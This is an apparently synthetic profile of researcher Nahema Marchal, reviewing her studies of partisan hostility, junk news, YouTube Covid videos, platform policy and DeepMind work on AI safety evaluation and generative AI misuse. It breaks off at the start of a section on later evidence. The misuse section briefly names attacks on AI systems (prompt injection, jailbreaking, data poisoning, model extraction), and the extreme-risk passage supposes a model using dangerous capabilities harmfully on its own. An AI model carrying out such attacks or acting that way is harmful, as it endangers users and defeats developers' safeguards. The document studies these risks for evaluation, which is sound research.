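# Nahema Marchal: career and research, from online polarization to trust in AI

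## Education, career and collaborators

Nahema Marchal is a political and social scientist at Google DeepMind, where she works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. She previously studied elections and social media. Her Oxford doctorate was on hostility between supporters of rival parties, and she also worked on several studies of misleading news online. Her AI research covers how to assess whether AI systems harm people, how people misuse them, and when people should trust their output.

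The work matters because technical tests of an AI system leave a lot out. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) described testing what a system can do as the main approach to safety at the time, and argued that such tests cannot establish whether anyone is harmed. ("Sociotechnical" means treating harm as the joint result of a technology, its users and the institutions around it.) For example, how much damage a chatbot's factual errors do depends on who reads them, whether the reader knows that a machine wrote the text, and whether fact-checkers are available to correct it. Marchal, the third of the paper's thirteen authors, had spent years on such questions about people and institutions.

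### Bristol, New York and Oxford

Marchal took a BSc in Political Science and International Relations at the University of Bristol, then studied political theory for a master's degree at the New School for Social Research in New York. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile page *With Dr Nahema Marchal* also lists her jobs before Oxford. She was a content editor at Dow Jones Media Group, part of the company that publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and a programme officer for several non-profit organisations, including the World Policy Institute and the Center for Public Scholarship.

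Marchal wrote a doctoral thesis, *Feeling all the (partisan) feels*, at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for research on the internet and society. The thesis examines what makes individuals dislike and distrust the other political side. Its three studies used a survey, a computer analysis of Reddit discussions and an experiment. The Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership, a British scheme for doctoral students in the social sciences, supported the research.

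While working on her doctorate, she was also a researcher at the Institute's Computational Propaganda Project. Computational propaganda is the use of automated accounts, algorithms and data about users to manipulate opinion online. Philip N. Howard, a professor of sociology, information and international affairs, led the Project and directs Oxford's Programme on Democracy and Technology (DemTech). Her page on DemTech's website lists her among its alumni, and the Oxford Internet Institute lists her as a former research associate.

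The Project published quickly and timed its work to public events. It released an analysis of news shared on Twitter on 21 May 2019, two days before voting began in the European Parliament elections, and another on 9 December 2019, three days before the British general election. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Institute published two memos within about a week. One covered English-language state-backed media from Russia, China, Iran and Turkey, and the other covered what people found when they searched YouTube for information about the virus. Marchal discussed the YouTube memo in the Institute's webinar series. A profile from her doctoral years, the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*, describes her as a regular source of comment for the *New York Times*, *Politico*, the *Financial Times* and the BBC.

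### Zurich

Between Oxford and DeepMind, Marchal was a postdoctoral research fellow in the Department of Political Science at the University of Zurich. The public record of her dates there is incomplete. In December 2021, Fabrizio Gilardi thanked her and two members of the department for comments in *Digital Technology, Politics, and Policy-Making* (Gilardi, 2021). In March 2022, the university's repository added *Be Nice or Leave Me Alone* (Marchal, 2022), her sole-authored article about political discussion on Reddit. That October, she, Gilardi and four others published *Content Moderation As a Political Issue* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2022), on the Twitter debate about the platform's ban of Donald Trump. She was therefore very probably in Zurich by the end of 2021, and her work with the group continued to appear through 2022.

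In his book, Gilardi compared doing this research from a university to a sand castle, "hard to do, and quick to decay". Technology companies own the data and have almost complete discretion over researchers' access to it. Findings age quickly because platforms keep changing their features and algorithms, and their users come and go.

Marchal's largest Zurich project avoided the first difficulty by using material that anyone can collect. In *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (2024), Marchal, Hoes and colleagues examined whether bad press makes social media companies change their rules. Marchal led the team, which gathered 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 26 American and British outlets, covering 2005 to 2021, and trained a classifier to identify those that criticised the companies. About a third did, and most of those were about Facebook. The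 team also recorded 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines.

The statistical model, which came partly from epidemiology, treated criticism like exposure to a harmful substance that builds up over time, and reset the total to zero whenever a platform changed a policy. Each additional unit of accumulated criticism was associated with a 6 per cent higher likelihood of a policy change, and the effect was strongest in the first three months after the previous change. The companies' profits made no detectable difference to this effect. Surprisingly, news of regulatory action was associated with a lower likelihood of change.

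ZeMKI, the media research centre at the University of Bremen where one of the co-authors works, described the study in its announcement *New Article* (2024) as the first attempt to measure at scale what earlier researchers had shown through cases and anecdotes. The study is observational, and the team did not draw a causal conclusion from it. A second limit, which seems at least as important, is that the model counts policy changes without regard to their content, so a platform that loosened a rule after a month of bad headlines is treated the same as one that tightened it. The evidence supports the view that sustained criticism comes before policy changes at these companies, but it does not show whether the critics get what they asked for.

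The article appeared in July 2024 with Marchal's Zurich affiliation, although she had been at DeepMind for at least ten months. This was probably due to the usual delay in academic publishing, since the team had presented the research at a conference in Paris in 2022.

### The move to Google DeepMind

The earliest sign of Marchal's move to Google DeepMind is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper first appeared in May 2023, and the version revised that September lists her at the company, so she had joined by September and probably by May. She was still there in March 2026, when *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) listed the company as her affiliation, without a job title.

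At Oxford and Zurich she had studied technology companies from outside, but after changing employers she studied AI from inside a company that builds it. Shevlane and colleagues made the case for such research, arguing that nothing can replace a developer's own testing because internal researchers know how a model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. They also wanted independent auditors, but admitted that there were too few.

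All thirteen researchers who wrote the 2023 evaluation paper worked for DeepMind, so employees of an AI developer were proposing how to judge AI developers' products. This raises a concern about independence but is no reason to reject the proposal, and outsiders can check much of the work. Weidinger and colleagues released their collection of existing safety tests to the public. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) relied on media reports of abuse rather than Google's private records of what its users do, although one of the search tools used to find the reports was proprietary.

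### Generative AI, agents and safety evaluation

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video, whereas older systems mostly analysed existing data. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Developers train such a model by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in a huge body of material and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, or parameters, to improve the predictions. They then fine-tune it with example answers and feedback on its own answers to make it useful in conversation. As Marchal and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper, the trained model's parameters store a vast amount of information about the world, which users can get at by asking questions. People therefore tend to treat language models as reference works, which is risky because a false answer can read as smoothly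 as a true one.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps with little human input. A chatbot answers a question about a disease, whereas an agent might search the medical literature, read a dozen papers, write a summary and file it in a shared database, with nobody checking the steps in between. The difference matters for Marchal's later work because such an agent changes the information that other people and other agents later use.

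Safety evaluation is the practice of finding out what harm an AI system could cause or has caused. Some of it is open-ended, such as watching how people use a product. Weidinger and colleagues describe a more formal kind, which starts from a particular harm, turns it into something observable, measures that, and compares the result with a standard. To test for stereotyped pictures, for example, a tester could ask an image generator for a thousand pictures of doctors and count the women. The tester must then decide whether to compare the result with the present share of women among doctors, an even split, or something else. Measurement can't settle that choice, which is why Weidinger and colleagues maintain that evaluation is never neutral.

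Another common method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on which Marchal is the fourth author, describes how to do this with language models.

The paper on extreme risks had a narrower focus than most safety testing. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and with severe disruption of the social and political order, including significant erosion of public discourse. They wanted developers to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. They left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how a system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, arguing that testing a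 model reveals less about them.

Five months after that paper first appeared, Weidinger and colleagues proposed extending evaluation to how people use AI systems and to the effects on society, much of which the earlier paper had set aside. Marchal is an author of both papers. The two positions can be reconciled, because a model that can guide someone through building a biological weapon is dangerous almost wherever a company releases it, while the harm from a model that writes persuasive falsehoods may vary greatly with the setting.

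### Collaborators

Marchal's share in these papers varies, as far as the order of authors is a guide.

| Paper | Date | Marchal's place | Co-authors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, on extreme risks | May 2023 | Eighth of 21 | Iason Gabriel |
| Weidinger and colleagues, on safety evaluation | October 2023 | Third of 13 | Laura Weidinger, Arianna Manzini, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac |
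| Marchal and colleagues, on misuse | June 2024 | First of 6, contributing equally with Rachel Xu | Rachel Xu, Beth Goldberg, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac |
| Weidinger and colleagues, on red teaming | 2024 | Fourth | Laura Weidinger |
| Marchal and colleagues, on trust | March 2026 | First of 8 | Geoff Keeling, Iason Gabriel |

Iason Gabriel, the most frequent name in the last column, is a political philosopher. A friend suggested he apply to DeepMind in 2017, according to Baird's (2026) profile for *The Guardian*, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. He was then a fellow of St John's College, Oxford, where he taught political theory and wrote about the ethical blind spots of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. He has worked at DeepMind ever since. For a time, he was the only philosopher at a leading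 AI laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, and his job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what his engineering colleagues were building. Marchal shares some of his training, as her master's degree is in political theory, and the 2026 paper on trust is closer to philosophy than to the surveys and experiments of her doctorate.

Laura Weidinger led the evaluation and red-teaming papers, and was at Google DeepMind when the first came out. William Isaac, also at DeepMind, is the last author on the evaluation and misuse papers, a position that research teams usually give to a senior member. Arianna Manzini also worked on the evaluation paper at DeepMind. Geoff Keeling, who co-authored work on trust with Marchal, is at Google Research, a separate part of the company.

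Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg joined the misuse study from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats such as disinformation and harassment. Of all these colleagues, they had the jobs closest to Marchal's earlier work at the Computational Propaganda Project.

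## Oxford research on partisan hostility and junk news

### Affective polarization

Marchal's doctoral thesis was about affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between supporters of rival parties. This hostility is distinct from disagreement over policy. Two British voters who both want more money for hospitals, stricter border controls and a carbon tax are still affectively polarized if each thinks the other's party is corrupt.

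Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 85 and the other side 20 has a score of 65, the gap between the two. The score drops if the person comes to like either the other side more or their own side less.

### Disagreeing with one's own party

Marchal probably completed the thesis after August 2020, when she was still a doctoral candidate, and before she moved to Zurich. Study I uses survey data on British people who identify with a party. Those who felt they disagreed with their own party on policy were less affectively polarized. For instance, a Labour supporter who thinks Labour is wrong about Europe would tend to be less hostile to Conservatives than one who agrees with Labour about everything.

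According to *Feeling all the (partisan) feels*, perceived conflict "curbs" polarization, but a survey alone is weak evidence for this causal claim. The cause could run the other way, since people devoted to their party may overlook their disagreements with it. And if polarization is measured as the gap between two ratings, disagreement could shrink that gap just by making people like their own side less.

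*Divided by the vote*, a study of the aftermath of the Brexit referendum, found that Leave and Remain identities cut across party lines and produced hostility as intense as partisanship did. A Labour supporter who voted Leave might detest Remainers but have little against Conservatives, and a measure based on parties would miss that hostility.

Later experimental evidence supports the idea that policy affects hostility, although it concerns disputes between parties. For *Beyond Observational Relationships* (2025), Gidron, Adams and colleagues surveyed 11,001 people in ten Western countries, including Britain. They randomly assigned about a third to describe the parties' disputes over economic issues, another third to describe those over cultural issues, and the rest to describe where they would like to go on holiday. Everyone then said how often they could trust supporters of opposing parties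 to do what is right for the country.

Both political questions lowered trust by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, a very small change compared with how widely answers spread around the average. Gidron and colleagues wanted to know whether there was any effect at all, and pointed out that a short prompt cannot reproduce years of political argument. Among people who got the cultural question, the extra distrust came from right-wing respondents who brought up immigration. This evidence is weaker because respondents chose whether to mention immigration.

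### Hostility on Reddit

In Study II, Marchal used computational methods to compare exchanges on r/politics, a Reddit forum about American politics, between ideologically opposed users with those between like-minded ones. She drew on social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to and therefore tend to favour those groups.

Marchal reported in *Communication Research* that the opposed pairs were significantly more negative. An exchange was more likely to end early than to continue if one user spoke negatively about the other's political side. Positive comments about the opposing side were more likely to get a positive reply than a negative one.

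Reddit was a convenient place to study this. *Integrated or Segregated?* (2024) cites earlier research that found cross-party exchanges were more common than like-minded ones in Reddit discussions of American politics, and echo chambers were weaker than on Twitter or Facebook. Because of these differences, the results from Reddit may not apply to Twitter or Facebook.

Marchal only observed these conversations, so the causes are uncertain. An insult may end a conversation, but a conversation that is already going badly may also lead to both the insult and the silence. Who takes part also matters. Kellogg Insight's *How Trolls Poison Political Discussions for Everyone Else* (2024) describes a study by Michalis Mamakos and Eli Finkel, who found that people who comment in partisan forums are the most uncivil whatever they are discussing. This could explain why political forums are unpleasant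 in general. It explains less well why opposed pairs are more negative than like-minded pairs in the same forum, unless the rudest users also seek out opponents.

The finding about tone has some later support. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions* (2025) examined controversial political posts on Reddit and found that the ones that avoided toxic replies used more polite language. It also found that a post's own toxicity only partly predicts the toxicity of its replies.

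### Messages that threaten a person's party

Study III, an experiment on exposure to partisan messages online, provides the thesis's best evidence about cause. Because the experiment controlled who saw which message, later differences between the groups are hard to attribute to the kind of person who seeks out partisan messages. Only messages that explicitly threatened and devalued a participant's own party changed participants' affective polarization. This suggests that much of the partisan talk people see online does little to make them more hostile, although the experiment cannot show how often people see such threatening messages in ordinary life.

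Other experiments have given mixed results. In 2018, Suhay, Bello-Pardo and Maurer published two experiments on partisan criticism online, which Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, summarised as evidence that incivility may be adding to polarization. However, Bruns (2025), in *Affective Polarisation amongst US Political Partisans on Reddit*, reported on a conference paper by Rachel Neo and Benjamin Johnson, who found no overall effect from uncivil Reddit threads. Marchal's distinction might reconcile these findings, since a thread can be rude without attacking the reader's party.

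### Whether the hostility does damage

In the thesis, Marchal wrote that scholars agree affective polarization raises serious concerns for public life. Most of the evidence for those concerns was correlational. In 2026, Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues published an experiment, with about 18,000 people in nine democracies, that tested whether hostility causes the harm attributed to it.

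They told a third of the participants that research shows the supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it warmed feelings towards the disliked side by three to ten points out of 100. Across the nine countries combined, participants who did the exercise became less inclined to avoid opponents or to approve of discrimination against them. They also became more supportive of basic democratic rights, such as the other side's right to stand in elections. Their support for aggression and their dissatisfaction with democracy did not change.

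The experiment shows that hostility can weaken support for opponents' rights in some countries, including Britain, where Marchal did her first study. Berntzen told the University of Bergen that "too much polarization is dangerous", but the results were mixed. The exercise did not change feelings in France, Spain or Brazil. In Italy, feelings warmed but several attitudes became less democratic. In the United States, the only exception mentioned in the university's account, the warming was too uncertain to distinguish from chance and had no clear effect on anything else.

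Another third of the participants read that the two sides have very little in common and listed differences between them. To the researchers' surprise, this did not make participants more hostile. That fits Study III, because being reminded of differences is very unlike hearing opponents attack one's own party.

### How the Oxford team identified junk news

Junk news is the Computational Propaganda Project's label for outlets that deliberately publish misleading, deceptive or incorrect information as if it were real news about politics, economics or culture. Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues (2019) set out the rules in the online supplement to *Junk News and Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election*. An outlet had to meet at least three of five criteria:

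- It lacks professional standards, for example by hiding who owns it or by never publishing corrections.
- Its style is emotional, with exaggeration, personal attacks and misleading headlines.
- It relies on false information or conspiracy theories and does not check facts.
- Its reporting is heavily biased.
- It imitates the look of established news.

The coders classified outlets, not individual stories, so an accurate article on a junk site counted as junk and a false one in a national newspaper counted as professional news. An outlet could also qualify as junk through its style, bias and poor standards without meeting the criterion about false information. The British list included Breitbart, a right-wing American site, and The Skwawkbox, a left-wing British blog.

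This breadth was partly deliberate. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Junk news declines on Twitter, but Facebook users still respond to disinformation* (2019), Marchal said that the most viral junk stories "do not peddle misinformation as such" but often spin the truth to discredit established media. Fact-checkers who looked only for false statements would miss many of these stories.

### The 2019 elections

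For *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections* (2019), Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues collected 584,062 tweets that used election hashtags in seven languages between 5 and 20 April. They extracted the links, and nine coders classified every source shared at least five times, with two people judging each one. Junk news made up an average of 3.6 per cent of the links, but the share varied widely.

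| Language of hashtags | Junk news, % of links | Professional news, % of links |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4 | 20.1 |
| Spanish | 1.6 | 44.6 |
| German | 2.8 | 28.1 |
| French | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| Swedish | 6.7 | 54.8 |
| Italian | 8.7 | 38.9 |
| Polish | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| All seven | 3.6 | 33.9 |

Users posting in Polish shared more junk news than professional news, although Polish and Swedish had the least traffic in the sample. The percentages are shares of all links, including those to party websites, campaign groups and other social media. Counting only links to junk or professional news, the junk share across the seven languages rises from under 4 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

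In First Draft's *5 lessons on information disorder from the EU elections*, Marchal said there was far less junk news than the researchers might have expected, and that "domestic, hyperpartisan and hybrid sites" dominated instead. Links to known Russian sites were very rare.

The British study covered a week in November 2019. The team collected 1.76 million tweets using 40 election hashtags, and three coders classified the sources that users had shared at least ten times. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Of 297,391 links, 5,189 led to junk news, which was 1.74 per cent of all links and about 3 per cent of news links.

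Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election*, described the 2019 level of junk news as a tenth of what the Project had found before the 2017 election. The fall was probably smaller, because *New study finds that one in 10 news sources shared online*, by the American media watchdog Media Matters, put the Project's 2017 figure at around 11 per cent, which would make the 2019 level about a sixth of it.

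### What a small share of links can show

These studies are good evidence that junk news was a small part of what people posted under election hashtags on Twitter. They are weaker evidence of how many people saw it. Twitter supplied at most 1 per cent of its public traffic and did not disclose how it chose the sample. A low average can also hide heavy exposure among a few users. If one user in fifty reads only junk news and everyone else reads none, the overall share is still 2 per cent.

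On Facebook, however, the average story from a popular junk outlet drew more likes, comments and shares than the average professional story in five of the seven European languages. Marchal and colleagues reported that these junk stories drew between 1.2 and 4 times as many interactions, but their German averages, 1,973 for junk stories and 315 for professional ones, give a ratio above six. Professional outlets still had a much wider total reach. Users shared stories from *The Guardian*'s website 3.4 million times in a month, about sixteen times as often as those from all the top junk sites combined.

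In Britain, junk outlets averaged 790 interactions per Facebook post, almost as many as the 820 for professional outlets, but only because of Breitbart. The supplement's figures show that Breitbart attracted 11.4 million of the 11.8 million interactions with the eighteen junk outlets, and without it the junk average falls to about 259. Marchal and colleagues understated this effect when they wrote that including Breitbart "slightly skewed" the averages. The counts also cover everything an outlet posted during the three weeks, so many of Breitbart's interactions probably came from Americans reading about America.

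The same problem probably affects the memo's finding about emotion. Laughing and angry responses made up 40 per cent of Facebook reactions to junk posts and 18 per cent of reactions to professional ones, which the team took as a sign of junk news's "polarizing potential". But the team did not measure whether readers became more hostile to rival parties. Of the 22 popular junk stories they analysed, eight mentioned the BBC or other established media. Anger at the BBC differs from feeling that one's own party is under attack, which was what mattered in Study III.

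The two election studies also do not measure belief, since people may share a link to mock it or believe a headline without sharing anything.

### Coronavirus videos on YouTube

In *Coronavirus EXPLAINED*, Marchal and Au (2020) examined what people would find if they searched YouTube for information about the pandemic. They used four popular British search terms: "coronavirus UK", "coronavirus China", "coronavirus symptoms" and "coronavirus conspiracy". For each term, on 20 March 2020, they collected the top 20 results and 60 related videos of the kind YouTube displays beside them. Less than 2 per cent of the 320 videos, or six at most, made unsubstantiated claims about the virus's origin, spread or cure.

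Junk and highly politicised videos attracted far more comments than other kinds, around 9,000 per million views, though some commenters may have been objecting. Only 0.3 per cent of videos, or one in the sample, came from governments and public health agencies, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *YouTube proving a popular source of reliable information on COVID-19* (2020). Marchal and Au argued that YouTube's design rewards likeability over expertise, which puts health institutions at a disadvantage to creators who are better at holding an audience.

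The searches did not account for personalised results, and they covered a single day. A larger problem is that people also reach videos without searching. The BBC's *Coronavirus* described a different study that started with the most-viewed videos and found misinformation in 19 of 69. BuzzFeed News, in an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, also found reliable news in the search results, but dozens of the 500 most-watched videos contained false or unconfirmed claims. The findings are compatible, because YouTube's search could work well while false videos reached large audiences by other routes.

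Six months after the searches, Marchal's co-author Hubert Au and others at the Project identified one such route in *COVID-related misinformation on YouTube* (Knuutila, Herasimenka et al., 2020), which found that false videos drew their audience largely from Facebook. Social media users shared them almost 20 million times, more than videos from YouTube's five largest English-language news sources combined. Facebook had put warning labels on 55 of the false videos, less than 1 per cent.

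In July 2020, Marchal warned against treating search and recommendation algorithms as the whole problem. She told the European Science-Media Hub that people who seek junk content, out of curiosity or for entertainment, "will always find it" if they know how to look. She argued that many viewers follow creators they like and trust, sometimes because those creators present themselves as outsiders. In her view, "the problem is that the content is there in the first place". She praised the platforms for acting quickly against coronavirus misinformation, but wanted them to show whether their new rules worked and whether they applied them consistently across countries.

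Her account explains why clean search results might not protect a determined viewer, but it leaves out people who were not looking. A video that a friend shares on Facebook can reach someone who would never have searched for it, and the later Oxford findings suggest that such sharing was a major route to viewers.

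## Evaluating AI in context and recording its misuse

Testing an AI system in isolation, like searching YouTube for false videos, may miss much of the harm because it arises elsewhere. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger and colleagues, including Marchal, takes this idea from safety engineering. Engineers can make a simple industrial process safe by checking each part separately, but this fails where software and people affect each other in many ways.

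### Three layers of evaluation

The paper sorts evaluations into three layers, each taking in more context than the last. Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its parts, such as its output and training data. Human interaction evaluation covers the people who use the system or see what it produces. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. The paper uses misinformation to show how researchers can work on all three layers at once.

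At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces falsehoods. They can check its statements against Wikipedia, or use a test such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats false answers learned from human writing. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm. Hardly anyone would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, while a fake video of police brutality could shape opinion before an election. Weidinger and colleagues therefore wanted testers to also assess how believable and politically relevant the output is. They admitted that relevance is hard to quantify and varies from place to place.

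Evaluation at the human interaction layer tests whether the output deceives or persuades people. Researchers can ask people to tell real images from synthetic ones, or measure what they believe after seeing false material. Marchal's thesis used a similar design to test whether partisan messages made people more hostile. Such experiments can also reveal side effects of safety measures. For instance, there is some evidence that labelling certain items as fake makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones.

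At the systemic layer, researchers look for changes in society as a whole, such as declining trust in news media or a growing share of synthetic material online. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, for example, compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure such effects until many people use a system, and by then it may be too late to prevent them. Forecasts and pilot releases give earlier warning, but the results of a small pilot may not hold once everyone has the technology.

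In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) proposed that model developers be mainly responsible for testing capabilities. Application developers and public authorities would study how people use the products, and outside groups would assess the effects on society. This division fits each group's expertise, but the outside groups would often need data that companies hold, the problem Gilardi described in research on social media.

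Shevlane and colleagues had dealt with context by assuming the worst. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that someone misused the model or that it used them harmfully on its own. The three-layer approach is a better guide to everyday harms but is too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the survey of evaluations found

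Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation they knew of that researchers had applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac reported that 85.6 per cent of these tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. The split is very lopsided, though it may exaggerate the imbalance in what researchers know, because the count gives a small automated test the same weight as a national study of the labour market.

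The lack of work on the two outer layers is what the paper calls the context gap. It also describes a coverage gap, meaning that some risks had few evaluations or none, and a multimodal gap, meaning that most evaluations dealt only with text. Three-quarters tested text output, four tested audio, and the team found none for video. (The paper's own list puts the explanations of the context and multimodal gaps under each other's headings.)

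Even a popular subject could be covered narrowly. Of 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups, 14 were about links between gender and occupation. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to December 2023, reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same three gaps. They also explained how the focus on jobs and gender had spread. Researchers built Winogender and WinoBias to test whether a language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Because these tests also show which jobs a model associates with men and women, developers began to use them as general tests of social bias. Other researchers then designed tests for image generators around the same idea, although tests of images did not have to focus on jobs and gender.

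Marchal was second author of that paper, which argues that AI developers could close the context gap with existing social science methods such as interviews, long-term studies and field observation. This seems right about the methods, but such studies cost more and take longer than an automated test, and a company about to release a product has little reason to wait for them.

### How far the gaps have closed

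Developers now accept the argument more widely than they act on it. According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Microsoft and Google DeepMind acknowledge that harm comes from the interaction between AI and its surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 2023 paper. Yet *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) still argued that measurements must apply to real-world performance, and *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises existing tests for being static and assuming that all users have the same experience.

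In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. For each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, they scored the detail of the reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from the method. The team found outside studies by searching for evaluations, so these would seldom score 0, whereas a developer scored 0 on every subject it left out.

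Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined since the early 2020s, and Reuel and colleagues found the same pattern within individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. In interviews, one developer said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. The decline has not been steady. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while the score for environmental impact fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

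Outside researchers now cover bias and harmful content in detail, so the coverage gap is smaller than it appears from developers' own reports. They can do much less on subjects where only the developer has the facts, such as energy use or the working conditions of the people who label data. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned those workers.

This survey cannot show whether the context gap has closed. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society because these depend on how a company deploys a model, and their main results do not separate text from images, audio or video. The 2023 percentages, now three years old, are therefore still the best available.

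### Recording what people do with generative AI

In *Generative AI Misuse*, published in June 2024, Marchal and colleagues set out to record how people had misused AI systems. A capability test, by contrast, shows what someone could do with such a system.

They defined misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI by individuals or organisations in ways that may cause harm, as well as attacks on AI systems themselves. This includes using a chatbot to mass-produce fake articles, but not a chatbot's own factual errors. The definition is broad enough to include some parody and researchers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses.

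The team drew up a list of tactics from earlier literature, then revised it using media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with their own keyword searches. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. Two authors independently read each report, noted the tactics involved and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not publish their initial rate of agreement, which the British junk news study included, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on the coders. The team also assigned each case one main goal, which they described as "an educated guess" based on the reporting.

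The paper's main division is between exploiting what a system can do and attacking the system itself. The paper lists ten tactics of the first kind. Attacks include prompt injection and jailbreaking, which subvert a model's instructions or safeguards; poisoning, which corrupts its training data; and model extraction, which steals its design or parameters.

Three of the ten tactics are easy to confuse:

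- **Impersonation** means acting as a real person. Before a primary election in New Hampshire, automated phone calls imitated President Biden's voice in an apparent attempt to discourage people from voting.
- **Appropriated likeness** means altering or using a real person's image without acting on that person's behalf. Someone changed photographs of detained Indian wrestlers, who had been protesting, to show them smiling.
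- **Sockpuppeting** means inventing people. A network of fake social media accounts defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.

The distinction is useful for preventing harm. A bank can check for impersonation by calling a customer back, but that doesn't help against a campaign that invents a thousand supporters. Sexual images of adults made without their consent and child sexual abuse material have their own categories because of the damage they do, regardless of the technique used to make them.

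### What the numbers show

A single case could involve several tactics, so the 191 cases produced 249 tactic counts.

| Goal | Tactic counts | Share of 249 | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 0 |
| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | 0 |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 0 |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | 28 |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Nine other categories | 34 | 13.7% | 2 |

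These percentages are shares of tactic counts, not of "reported cases", as Marchal and colleagues mistakenly call them. Opinion manipulation would be the goal in 35 per cent of cases if each of its 66 counts came from a separate case, but in far fewer if many came from campaigns that combined several tactics. The order of profit and fraud is also uncertain. Content farming, a common way to make money, typically combines fabrication with mass production and so adds two counts, whereas a fake celebrity advertisement for an investment scam adds one.

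Exploitation of AI systems' ordinary abilities accounts for 219 of the 249 counts, or 88 per cent, and attacks on the systems account for the other 30. Of those attacks, 28 were research demonstrations. Outside research, only 2 of 212 counts were attacks. One was an effort to stop companies from training models on copyrighted art, and the other gave users a chatbot without the usual restrictions.

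The paper concludes from this that most reported misuse required little technical expertise. The figures support only the narrower claim that few reported cases involved attacks on AI systems, because they don't measure skill. In one case, fraudsters imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and persuaded the worker to transfer $25 million. The paper counts this as impersonation, as it would a crude voice clone, though it must have taken considerable planning.

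The team acknowledged that press coverage is also a problem. Journalists prefer sensational stories, covert operations may never come to light, and companies can keep attacks on their systems private. Using AI to disguise malicious code leaves much less for a reporter to find than faking a politician's voice. These omissions probably make misuse look less technical than it was. Newspapers also rarely report ordinary scams or bullying in one school, which creates some bias in the other direction. The evidence is good for publicly visible misuse in 2023 and early 2024, but much weaker for misuse as a whole. Marchal and colleagues wanted companies to pool anonymised records of incidents, as the aviation industry does.

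The paper also found uses of AI that may break no rule. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent favourable news stories for a campaign website. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns. Marchal and colleagues worried that such uses, together with mass-produced synthetic text, would make people distrust genuine information, and that public figures would dismiss real recordings as fake. They gave examples of public figures doing this. But a collection of incidents cannot show whether public trust has fallen. That question belongs to the systemic layer of the 2023 framework.

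Marchal and her colleagues based their advice on the kinds of misuse they found. Developers can filter training data or block certain requests, but countering a scam that relies on a victim's trust in a familiar voice also requires measures aimed at the public. The researchers suggested "prebunking", or teaching people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. They considered watermarks and detection software helpful but far from sufficient, and thought restricting a model's capabilities might be justified where the risk was high.

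### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks were the goal in only 3 of the 249 tactic counts. Most of the later evidence is about cyberattacks, which press reports were least likely to cover fully.

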